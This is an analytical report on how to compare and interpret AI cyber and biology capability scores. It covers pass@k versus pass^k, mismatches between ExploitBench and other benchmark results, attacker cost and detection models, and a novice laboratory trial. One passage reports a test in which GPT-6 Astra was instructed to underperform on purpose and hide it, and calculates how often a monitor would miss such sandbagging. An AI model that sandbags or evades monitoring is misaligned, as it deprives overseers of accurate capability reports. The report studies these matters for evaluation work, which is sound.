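The limits derived earlier rule out a reversal in ranking if one model's pass@1 is higher than the pass@k that the equal-difficulty formula gives for the other. This requires a very large lead. A model with a pass@1 of 5% could have a pass@12 as high as 46%, so another model is certain to stay ahead only if its pass@1 is above 46%.

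## Checking whether two developers' scores can be compared

Two developers can both report pass@12 and still measure different things, for example if one left out the hardest tasks or gave its model twice as long. A reader can check which model each difference favours. If they all favour the lower-scoring model, the other model would still lead without them. If some favour the higher-scoring model, the reader has to estimate whether their effect is large enough to explain the gap.

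### What to check

| Check | Typical mismatch | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One developer leaves some out | Up if the missing tasks are hard, down if they are easy |
| Number of attempts (k) | One developer allows more | Up if the best attempt counts, no systematic change for an average |
| Estimator | One developer counts any success in n attempts but calls it pass@k | Up if n is larger than k |
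| Limits on each attempt | One developer allows more time, tokens or steps | Usually up |
| Tools, prompts and reasoning effort | One developer uses better software or picks the best of several settings | Usually up, but some models do worse |
| Partial credit | One developer rewards incomplete success | Up |
| Safeguards | One developer leaves them on | Down if refusals count as failures, up if they count as successes |

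Readers can calculate the most that missing tasks could change an average score. For example, on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, OpenAI reported an average success rate of 59% for Astra on ten challenges, while Anthropic reported 47.0% for its model Mythos 5 on nine. If those nine are among the ten, Mythos 5 would average between 42% and 52% on the full set, depending on how it did on the tenth, so the missing challenge can't explain Astra's lead. Other differences might, because Irregular tested Astra, while Anthropic tested Mythos 5 itself.

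Several mismatches can also affect a score in opposite directions, so a reader who knows about only one of them may misjudge their combined effect. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). In September OpenAI removed the time limit, which should have raised the score, but it also capped the number of tokens and kept the model offline, and Sol's score fell to 30.3%.

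The rule for what counts as a success can matter even more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview captured the secret string on 226 ExploitGym tasks but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them, and the test counts only those 157. An AI judge decides which flaw the model used, so a lenient judge would raise the score. In Anthropic's later runs for Opus 5, the judge was the same model as the one being tested.

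Reasoning effort is easy to overlook when comparing scores. In its comparison tables for Astra, OpenAI reported each model's highest score across effort settings. This is a best-of-n score over settings, so it tends to be slightly higher than a score at one setting chosen in advance.

### Six rules for one benchmark

ExploitBench is a good test of this procedure because both OpenAI and Anthropic report it. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 "capability flags", from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running code of the attacker's choice). A program checks each flag.

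Most of the published scores pool several attempts and count a flag if any attempt captured it. If one attempt crashes the program and another reads protected memory, the model gets both flags.

| Source | Attempts pooled | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley, May 2026 | 3 | Number of flaws on which the model reached each level |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 6 (3 in each of two set-ups) | Number of flaws on which the model achieved code execution |
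| OpenAI, July 2026 | 5 | Share of the 16 flags |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3, chosen at random from 5 | Share of the available flags |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5 | Share of the 16 flags, with full credit for code execution |
| Epoch AI, from the public leaderboard | None | Average share of flags in a single attempt |

In May, Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported 21. Both figures are correct, because the first covers only a plain set-up and the second combines it with a "nudged" one, in which the software told the model to continue if it stopped early and to wrap up when its budget was running out. Each model had three attempts in each set-up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws in the plain set-up and 16 in the nudged one, so for the combined total to be 21, it must have succeeded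 on 13 of them in both.

The nudges helped some models and hurt others. Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of the benchmark on 22 flaws with nudges and 13 without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 with nudges and 16 without. Gemini also had about three times as many technical failures that ended attempts early. Comparing a model tested with nudges to one tested without them could therefore overstate or understate the first model's relative ability.

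In July, OpenAI scored each flaw by counting the flags the model had shown in any of five attempts and dividing by 16. In September, it began giving all 16 flags for any flaw on which the model achieved code execution. That is reasonable, because an ExploitBench attempt ends as soon as the model executes code. The July rule would have penalised a model that got there directly, since it might not have shown some of the lesser abilities first.

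OpenAI said that the new rule and changes to the software that ran the test raised scores "slightly". Sol's published score rose from 73.5% to 78.5%. OpenAI also warned that its comparison figures might come from later versions of a model, so the rule may not account for all five points.

### Which leads survive

Both of OpenAI's launch posts compare its models with Anthropic's. The July table lists Mythos 5 at 78% and Opus 4.8 at 40%, and the September table lists Opus 5 at 70%. All three figures match Anthropic's scores from the nudged set-up, which pool three attempts. According to a footnote to the July table, all models had five attempts. Anthropic also made five attempts but pooled only three, so OpenAI probably reused Anthropic's figures without recalculating them.

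Anthropic's other results limit how much two more attempts could have added. Opus 5 earned an average of 10.14 flags per attempt, or 63% of the 16. Pooling three attempts raised that to 70%, so the second and third attempts together added about 7 points. A fourth and fifth would add no more than that on average, since each extra attempt finds fewer new flags than the one before. Opus 5's score with five attempts would therefore be between 70% and 77%. The same calculation gives the other ranges in the table:

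| Comparison | Published scores | Anthropic's model with five attempts | Does the lead survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Opus 5 | 100% and 70% | 70–77% | Yes |
| Sol and Opus 4.8 | 73.5% and 40% | 40–45% | Yes |
| Sol and Opus 5 | 78.5% and 70% | 70–77% | Not established |
| Sol and Mythos 5 | 73.5% or 78.5%, and 78% | 78–89% | Not established |

The ranges assume that all 16 flags were available for every flaw and that the random choice of three attempts was typical.

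Sol leads Opus 5 by 8.5 points in the September table. Under the July rule, Sol scored 73.5%, which is within the range for Opus 5. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's score already gives full credit for code execution. If it does, Sol's September score is the right one to use, and its lead could be as small as 2 points. If it doesn't, the two models may be equal, or Opus 5 may be ahead.

Mythos 5 leads Sol by 4.5 points using OpenAI's July figure for Sol, but trails by half a point using the September figure. Pooling five attempts for both would help Mythos 5, but Mythos 5's score came from the nudged set-up, and OpenAI did not specify which set-up it used for Sol. Nudging raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 flags to 10.14, a gain of about 3 points. Mythos 5 is probably the stronger of the two on this test, but the published scores don't prove it.

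Sol's lead over Opus 4.8 is much more certain. Opus 4.8 achieved code execution only twice in all its attempts, so giving it full credit for those successes could add at most 5 points. Even with those points and two more pooled attempts, it would score about 50%.

Astra's 100% needs more care, because a model can fail many attempts and still get a perfect score under a generous rule. Code execution is one of the 16 flags, so Astra must have achieved it at least once on every flaw. One success in five attempts on each flaw would have been enough, so its average success rate could have been as low as 20%. Opus 5's average was apparently higher, at 24%, or 99 successes in 410 attempts if each set-up had five attempts per flaw.

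However, a model with a 20% success rate would almost never succeed on all 41 flaws, even with five attempts at each. With an average success rate of 41%, its chance of doing so would still be at most 5%. Astra's true average was therefore very probably above 41%, and it also scored 100% at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tested. The differences in scoring therefore don't explain its lead over Opus 5.

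Memory may still explain part of that lead. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. ExploitBench counted this as a success, but ExploitGym would not have.

OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% can't be used to measure how much it remembered, because the scoring rule seems to have changed as well and, as OpenAI noted, some of the new flaws may not allow code execution at all. The share of the 20 flaws exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%, so the new figures are more likely to be averages over attempts, which are lower than any-success scores.

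### Turns, tokens and dollars

Matching the number of attempts does not make two scores comparable if one developer's attempts contain much more work. In a single ExploitBench attempt, a model can submit as many attacks as it likes, and it keeps every flag it earns. If it submits 20 attacks and only the last one works, ExploitBench records one successful attempt. If the test software had restarted the model after each failure, the same work would have counted as 20 attempts with a success rate of 5%.

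An attempt can also contain several agents working at the same time. OpenAI's Ultra mode coordinates four agents by default. On SEC-Bench Pro, the test of finding flaws in browser components, OpenAI reported 74.3% for Sol in this mode and 71.2% without it. An Ultra run still counts as one attempt, although it may use several times as much computing power.

Testers can avoid this problem by giving each model the same total budget and letting it divide the budget in any way. They then have to choose a unit for the budget, and each unit favours some models over others.

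ExploitBench allows 300 turns per attempt, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose turns because they wanted to measure ability separately from prices and server speeds. In their tests, the number of turns models needed to reach the same level varied within a factor of about two, while the time they took varied by more than a factor of ten. But a turn limit penalises a model that works in many small steps. OpenAI called Sol's 5.5% on the newer flaws an artifact of the 300-turn limit, and found that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, which was still less than a third of Astra's 39.0%.

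A score under a time limit shows what a model can do before a defender reacts, but it also depends on how busy the developer's servers are. Lee and Brumley pointed out that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others. Anthropic raised the time limit on ExploitBench from five hours to 12 so that attempts with slow, careful reasoning would not run out of time before reaching the turn limit.

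A count of output tokens includes any retries within an attempt. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as "competitive" with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. At pass@4 on SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol and solved far more tasks, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. However, a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model, and the count leaves out the text the model reads.

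Comparing scores at equal dollar cost comes closest to what an attacker cares about. In the plain set-up of ExploitBench, an attempt cost an average of $204 for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5, according to Lee and Brumley. About $600 would therefore buy three attempts by Mythos Preview or 12 by GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, its cost fell to about $10 per attempt, so the same budget would buy about 60. Comparing the models at three attempts each measures their relative ability, but it does not show what an attacker with $600 could achieve.

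Dollar figures also depend on how developers charge. Lee and Brumley found that sending requests directly to the developer halved the cost of an attempt, because the developer then charged less for text it had already processed. The score did not change. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful attack was a third of Sol's, but it assumed that both models had the same price per token. At the prices in OpenAI's launch posts, Astra costs twice as much as Sol for input and 1.7 times as much for output, so its cost per success would be between 56% and 67% of Sol's.

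The best way to compare two developers' scores depends on the purpose. To judge an attacker's options, testers should plot the score against total cost, including failed attempts. They should also publish the number of tokens used, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### What a report has to disclose

A reader who wants to recompute a score needs these facts:

- the tasks, with a reason for each one left out
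- the number of attempts (n) and successes (c) for each task
- the value of k and the formula used
- the limits on turns, tokens and time, and how often attempts reached them
- the model version, reasoning effort, tools and prompts
- the number of crashed or discarded attempts
- the rule for partial credit
- the safeguards that were active, and the number of refusals

A developer can publish n and c for each task without revealing the content of a dangerous test if it labels the tasks by number.

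For ExploitBench, a report also needs to show which flags the model earned together in the same attempt. If it gives only the number of times the model earned each flag, readers can pool all five attempts but can't always calculate the score for three attempts with full credit for code execution. The complete record for one model in one set-up would be 3,280 yes-or-no entries (41 flaws, five attempts and 16 flags), which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

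Neither company published this record in its system card, and each left out something that the other included:

| Information about ExploitBench | OpenAI's card for Astra | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made and pooled | Five made, five pooled | Five made, three pooled |
| Average flags per attempt | Not given | Given |
| Credit for code execution | Full credit | Not specified |
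| Turn limit | Not specified | 300 |
| Nudges | Not specified | Results with and without |
| Flags for each flaw and attempt | Not given | Not given |

More openness is possible. Lee and Brumley released their code and the transcripts for all the publicly available models they tested. Cheng and colleagues reported that Anthropic gave the benchmark's creators its results and transcripts to verify. An unofficial collection, *Independent ExploitBench Results*, includes transcripts, records of tool use and details of each run so that others can audit the scores.

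Existing guidance covers part of the list. Under the STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, developers should state how many test items they used and how these relate to the full set. They should also report which safeguards were active, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. These details would expose many of the mismatches described above. But a developer could meet the last two requirements with just a number of runs and an error range, which aren't enough to calculate pass@k.

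Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to look for broken tools, refusals or wrongly graded answers, which success counts alone would not reveal. Five samples are far too few to recompute a score based on hundreds of attempts, so officials would also need the success counts for each task.

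## What a retry costs on a computer and in a laboratory

A score based on the best of several attempts is realistic only if someone could keep trying after the failed ones. A failed attempt may cost a dollar or two on a computer, but in a laboratory it can take weeks, and the experimenter may not know what went wrong. The number of attempts that testers can justify therefore depends on the kind of attack.

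### The price of a first success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get a first success, so:

expected cost of a first success = c/p

At $10 per attempt and a 10% success rate, the expected cost of one success is $100. A 90% chance of at least one success takes 22 attempts, or $220. The cost per attempt also has to include checking the result. If an expert spends $100 worth of time inspecting each attempt, the expected cost rises to $1,100.

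A defender who notices failed attempts imposes a different limit. Suppose each failure has a chance d of being detected, and detection ends the attack. An attempt can then succeed, fail and alert the defender, or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the attack, so:

chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1−p)d)

The table applies this to an attack with a 10% success rate. The last column gives the number of attempts that would produce the same chance of success if nobody were watching.

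| Chance of detecting a failure (d) | Chance of success before detection | Equivalent number of unwatched attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No limit |
| 2% | 85% | 18 |
| 10% | 53% | 7 |
| 50% | 18% | 2 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 |

A patient attacker always succeeds eventually if defenders never notice failures. If defenders notice every failure, the attacker gets one attempt, so pass@1 is the right score. If they notice a fraction d of failures, the attacker's chance of success is at most pass@k with k = 1/d. For example, if defenders catch one failure in five, a k above five overstates the threat to that target, however little each attempt costs.

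### What attempts cost on a computer

In Anthropic's CyberGym tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 30% of flaws with one attempt at each and 67% with 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per flaw, or $1.50 per attempt. At that price, one attempt at each of 100 flaws would cost $150 and reproduce about 30 of them, for $5 each. Up to 29 more attempts at each of the remaining 70 would cost at most about $3,050 and reproduce another 37, for up to $83 each. The later successes are more expensive because the easy flaws have already been reproduced. Dividing the price of an attempt by the average success rate gives $5 per success and misses this increase, so testers should do the calculation for each task separately.

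Even $83 is very little for a working attack, though reproducing a known flaw is only an early step towards one. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range gives a better idea of the cost of a whole intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures for the two models that completed it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
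|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |

Both models cost roughly $10 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Every run by GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so its cost per success was the same as its cost per run, typically $168. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, but even that rate would raise the typical cost per success to only about $215. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so its cost per success can't be calculated, and if it is unable to complete the range, a larger budget wouldn't help.

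Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* estimates that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's. It describes the saving as applying to "successful runs", so the estimate may leave out the money spent on failures. Including that money would favour Astra further. On CyScenarioBench, Sol's average success rate was 27%, so it made 3.7 attempts for every success, while Astra made 1.7. If the estimate excludes failed attempts and they cost as much as successful ones, Astra's cost per success on that test would be about 15% of Sol's, before allowing for Astra's higher prices.

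### When the target can respond

Such prices are for attacks on targets without active defenders. AISI's hardest range had none, and its earlier ranges also lacked penalties for setting off alerts, so d in the formula was zero.

A failed attack on a real company may lock an account, reveal the attacker's method or prompt the company to fix the flaw. The next attempt is then less likely to succeed and more likely to be detected. The formula holds both probabilities constant, so it overestimates the chances of success for an attacker whose failures alert the defenders.

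However, attackers can make many of their failed attempts in private. They can install the target's software on their own machines and develop the attack there before using it on the real target. Suppose the private stage succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attacker makes up to 30. The live stage succeeds 60% of the time, and the defenders catch half of the failures. The attacker has a 96% chance of passing the first stage and a 75% chance of passing the second, or 72% overall. A test that ran both stages together would give a pass@1 of 6% and a pass@30 of 84%, and neither describes this attacker well. Testers would do better to score the stages separately, with a large k for the private one and an estimate of d for the live one.

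Few good estimates of d exist. Irregular's evasion challenges don't measure it directly, but Astra did no better on them than Sol, which suggests that avoiding detection has improved much less than finding and exploiting flaws.

Detection limits retries against a single target, but a criminal willing to break into any company can move on to another after being detected. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of detection, the attacker has only an 18% chance of breaking into a given company but can expect to break into 18 out of 100, provided that the companies don't warn each other. A large k may therefore be more appropriate for assessing the risk of ordinary crime than the risk of an attack on a particular power grid.

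The company that runs a model may be able to see attempts that are hidden from everyone else. OpenAI includes repeated attempts in its threat model for Astra, and it can block requests and ban accounts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting the user banned, the chance of at least one ban over 30 attempts would be 79%. The institute's cost figures don't include this risk, because the models' safeguards were off. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't face it.

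### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In a laboratory, a failed attempt uses up materials and days of work. If the materials are dangerous, retrying also exposes the experimenter to them again. Several attempts can run side by side only if there is enough equipment and someone to look after them.

The best evidence on how novices cope with this comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

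The participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate so that nobody produced anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

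The success rates below cover everyone in each group. The attempts are the median number that it took to succeed.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with AI | Attempts, internet only | Attempts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
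| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The main outcome was success at all three of the middle tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed it, so the trial found no significant benefit. It could easily have missed a real benefit, because Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

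The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who stayed for nearly the whole trial, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

In the trial, the time a retry took also varied greatly between tasks in the same laboratory. Half of the internet group had mastered measuring liquids after about three days, and the typical successful participant had needed eight attempts. Growing cells took fewer attempts, but it took 45 days for half of the group to succeed. A participant allowed unlimited attempts at a slow task can have time for only a few in eight weeks.

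Failures were also spread unevenly across the participants. Nine of the 153 completed all three middle tasks: growing cells, producing virus and assembling DNA. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at growing cells. Given that requirement, about four would have completed all three if success at virus production had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA. The numbers are small, but some people seem to have been good at several tasks while others were stuck on most of them. Another attempt helps someone who is stuck less than the average success rate implies.

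AI was often little help with troubleshooting when participants most needed it. They could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and materials. The group with AI started ordering materials sooner than the other group but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

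These results don't set an upper limit on how much AI could help a novice today. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The participants also worked only four hours a day and could not ask another person for help. In other ways, their task was easier than a real attacker's would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, ready access to materials and no reason to fear discovery.

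### Eight steps in a row

A laboratory project usually requires several steps to succeed one after another. Suppose there are eight, each with a 70% chance of success. With one try at each step, the chance of completing all eight is 0.7^8, or 6%. With three tries at each, every step has a 97.3% chance of success, and the chance of completing all eight rises to 80%.

That large improvement assumes that failures are independent, so that a second try has the same 70% chance as the first, and that the experimenter notices each failure before moving on. The first assumption is wrong if the experimenter has misunderstood the step or bought the wrong material, because repeating the step will fail again. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. In the third column, half of the failures come from a mistake the experimenter repeats on every try. In the last, the experimenter overlooks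 half of the failures and continues with useless material.

| Tries at each step | Independent failures, all noticed | Half of failures repeat | Half of failures overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 47% | 21% | 18% |
| 3 | 80% | 26% | 21% |
| 5 | 98% | 27% | 21% |

With either problem, tries after the third add almost nothing. The last column uses the same formula as the one for an attack on a watched network, except that d is now the chance that the experimenter misses a failure. A hacker benefits when nobody notices the failures, but an attacker in a laboratory needs to notice them.

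The time needed also depends on how far back a failure sends the experimenter. If one try at a step takes a week, the averages are:

| After a failure, the experimenter | Average time to finish all eight steps | Risk of an accident or discovery over that time, at 2% per try |
|---|---|---|
| Notices at once and repeats the step | 11 weeks | 20% |
| Notices at once but has to start again from step one | 54 weeks | 66% |
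| Notices only at the end and starts again | 139 weeks | 94% |

The success rate of each step is the same in all three cases. A model that helped an experimenter test the material after each step, and save some of it, could therefore be more useful than one that slightly improved the instructions.

### How many attempts a laboratory allows

Across the trial's three core tasks, the typical successful participant needed two to four attempts. A rough calculation gives a similar number. An experimenter who has a year for an eight-step project and needs two weeks per try can make 26 tries, or about three per step. For a small group, a k of two to four is therefore reasonable when a step's failure is easy to see, but k should be one when the failure shows up only at the end of the project. A wealthy organisation with four teams working in parallel could make about 13 tries per step, so testers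 should say which kind of group they have in mind.

In a laboratory, k is the number of experiments someone can carry out, however many questions they can ask a model. A novice could collect 100 protocols from a model in an afternoon. If they can't tell which are good and have time to try only three, their chance of trying at least one that works is pass@3. Pass@10 or pass@30 would overstate that chance by counting protocols they have no time to try.

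Better AI troubleshooting would change this calculation mainly by making each retry more likely to work. In the eight-step example, suppose a model could diagnose failures well enough to raise the success rate of a second try from 70% to 90%. Two tries at each step would then give a 78% chance of finishing, nearly as good as three tries without a diagnosis. The help would be even more useful to someone who keeps repeating a mistake or overlooking failures, because extra tries alone barely help that person. Pass@k cannot measure this benefit, since every attempt starts fresh. To measure it, testers would have to show the model a failed result and score its advice for the next try.

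OpenAI's threat model for biology also rests on troubleshooting. The company worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one of its defences, because it thinks an attacker would probably need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting" over many steps. Astra has exceeded OpenAI's expert benchmarks on several written troubleshooting tests, so the 2025 trial is a weak guide to how much current models can help. But OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion that Astra must be treated as High in biology.

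Automated laboratories would make retries in physical work more like retries in hacking. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it is studying for its Critical level in biology. Machines could run many tries side by side and measure the result of each step, so fewer failures would go unnoticed and a larger k would be justified. But if the machines belonged to a company that screened its customers' work, every try would risk discovery. Suppose the company flagged one run in ten, whether or not the run succeeded, and stopped the project at the first flag. The chance of completing the eight steps would then be 31%, even with unlimited tries. An attacker who owned the machines would avoid that screening.

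## Measuring threats that need repeated success

Some attacks fail as soon as one step goes wrong, so the attacker can't benefit from retries. The danger of these attacks depends on how reliably the model succeeds. Pass^k measures this as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which falls quickly as k grows. A model that succeeds in 90% of attempts has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

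| Success rate per attempt | 3 in a row | 10 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

### Which harms depend on reliability

An intruder who wants to stay hidden in a network for months has to avoid detection with every action. If each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of taking 100 actions without raising one is 37%. Here k is the number of risky actions in one operation.

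A model that secretly worked against its developer would also need to succeed repeatedly. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on programming tasks deliberately and hide it. The first layer of the company's monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of these runs, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. But a model would have to escape notice many times to lower its score on a whole test. At 2.1% per run, the chance of at least one flag in 50 runs is 65%. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, and if the monitor has a blind spot, it could miss all 50. Catching the model would also require someone to follow up a single flag.

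A criminal campaign against many targets usually needs less reliability. Someone who attacks 1,000 companies once each can expect the number of victims to be 1,000 times the average success rate, so pass@1 is the right score if the test tasks resemble attacks on those companies. Reliability matters if the attacker must compromise every target, such as a system and all its backups, or if one failed attack would warn the others.

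### Pass^k and the reliability of agents

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for customer-service agents. The agents handled requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, while a second language model played the customer. A program checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the correct state. The request stayed the same in every attempt, but the wording of the conversation varied.

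GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Newer models still vary a lot in reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports these results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks:

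| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart at pass@1, but Astra's pass^20 is more than two and a half times as high as Kimi-K3's. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but solved few of them every time.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

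One measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p−1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This separates consistency from ability, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it would give a perfect score to a harmless model that failed every attempt, whereas pass^k is high only when the model succeeds consistently.

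Pass^k is also very sensitive to faults in the test. If the grading software wrongly rejects 5% of correct results at random, a perfect model's pass@1 falls to 95%, but its pass^10 falls to 60%. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on a model's abilities, and such faults make it more pessimistic. Faults in tests are a real concern. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

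### Why pass@1 is a poor measure of consistency

OpenAI chose pass@1 to measure "consistency in operations", which it said lets an attacker do damage on a larger scale or avoid detection. It calculated the score from three attempts at each task in CVE-Bench, a public test on flaws in web applications.

A model that solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt and a model that solves every task half the time both have a pass@1 of 50%. An attacker who needs ten successes in a row with the same technique could choose a technique that the first model always carries out correctly, but would almost certainly fail with the second model.

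The difference disappears if the operation consists of ten different tasks drawn at random from a large pool. Either model has a 50% chance of completing each task, so both have a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. Pass@1 is enough to calculate this chance, but it doesn't measure how well a model repeats one particular task.

OpenAI's concerns about cost and detection partly support its choice, because pass@1 measures how many failures an attacker would produce by trying every task equally often. But an attacker using the first model would soon learn which tasks were hopeless and stop attempting them, leaving no more failures to detect. With the second model, half of all attempts would keep failing.

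OpenAI could have addressed this with the attempts it had already made. GPT-5.4's score corresponds to 88 successes and 14 failures across 34 tasks. If the failures fell on as few tasks as possible, the model solved 29 tasks in all three attempts, for a pass^3 of 85%. If each failure was on a different task, it solved 20 in all three, for a pass^3 of 59%.

Three attempts per task are enough to distinguish the two 50% models. On 34 tasks, the first would succeed three times out of three on 17, and the second on about four. But three attempts can't prove that a model is reliable on any one task, since a model with a 37% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. They are also weak evidence about longer runs. Even if GPT-5.4's true average is exactly 86%, its pass^10 could be anywhere from 22% to 86%.

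Some benchmarks already report more scores from the same number of attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3, and finds that pass^3 is typically two to three times lower than pass@3. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, also reports pass@3 and pass^3. Astra's two scores were equal on one group of tasks, so it must have solved each of those tasks in all three attempts or in none.

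*Bank-World* (2026) goes further by sorting 25 banking tasks by how often a model succeeded in eight attempts. The pass@8 column below follows from its counts:

| Model | Never solved | Solved 1–7 times | Solved 8 times | pass@8 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 13% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 27% | 24% |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 6% | 4% |

Grok ranks first if one success is enough, but Opus ranks first if every attempt has to succeed. The ranking also depends on k, since Gemini is ahead of Grok at pass^4 but behind at pass^8. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities could publish counts like these without revealing anything about the tasks.

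### What hazard reports offer instead

Reports on dangerous capabilities almost never include pass^k. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly score their hacking tests with averages, pass@k or any-success counts. Anthropic used pass@30 even for attacks on remote servers, which it thought would probably require at least consistent success.

An average and an any-success count from the same test can together give a rough idea of pass^k. The next table does this for Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks, treating the averages as the models' true success rates:

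| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Possible pass^3 | Possible pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 | 25–57% | 1–53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 | 5–23% | under 0.1% to 20% |

The lowest values apply if a model was equally good at all the scenarios it solved, and the highest apply if it nearly always solved some of them and almost never solved the others. Astra's lowest possible pass^3 is above Sol's highest, so Astra was more reliable over three attempts at these scenarios. Over ten attempts the ranges overlap, so we would need the success rates for each scenario to tell which model was more reliable.

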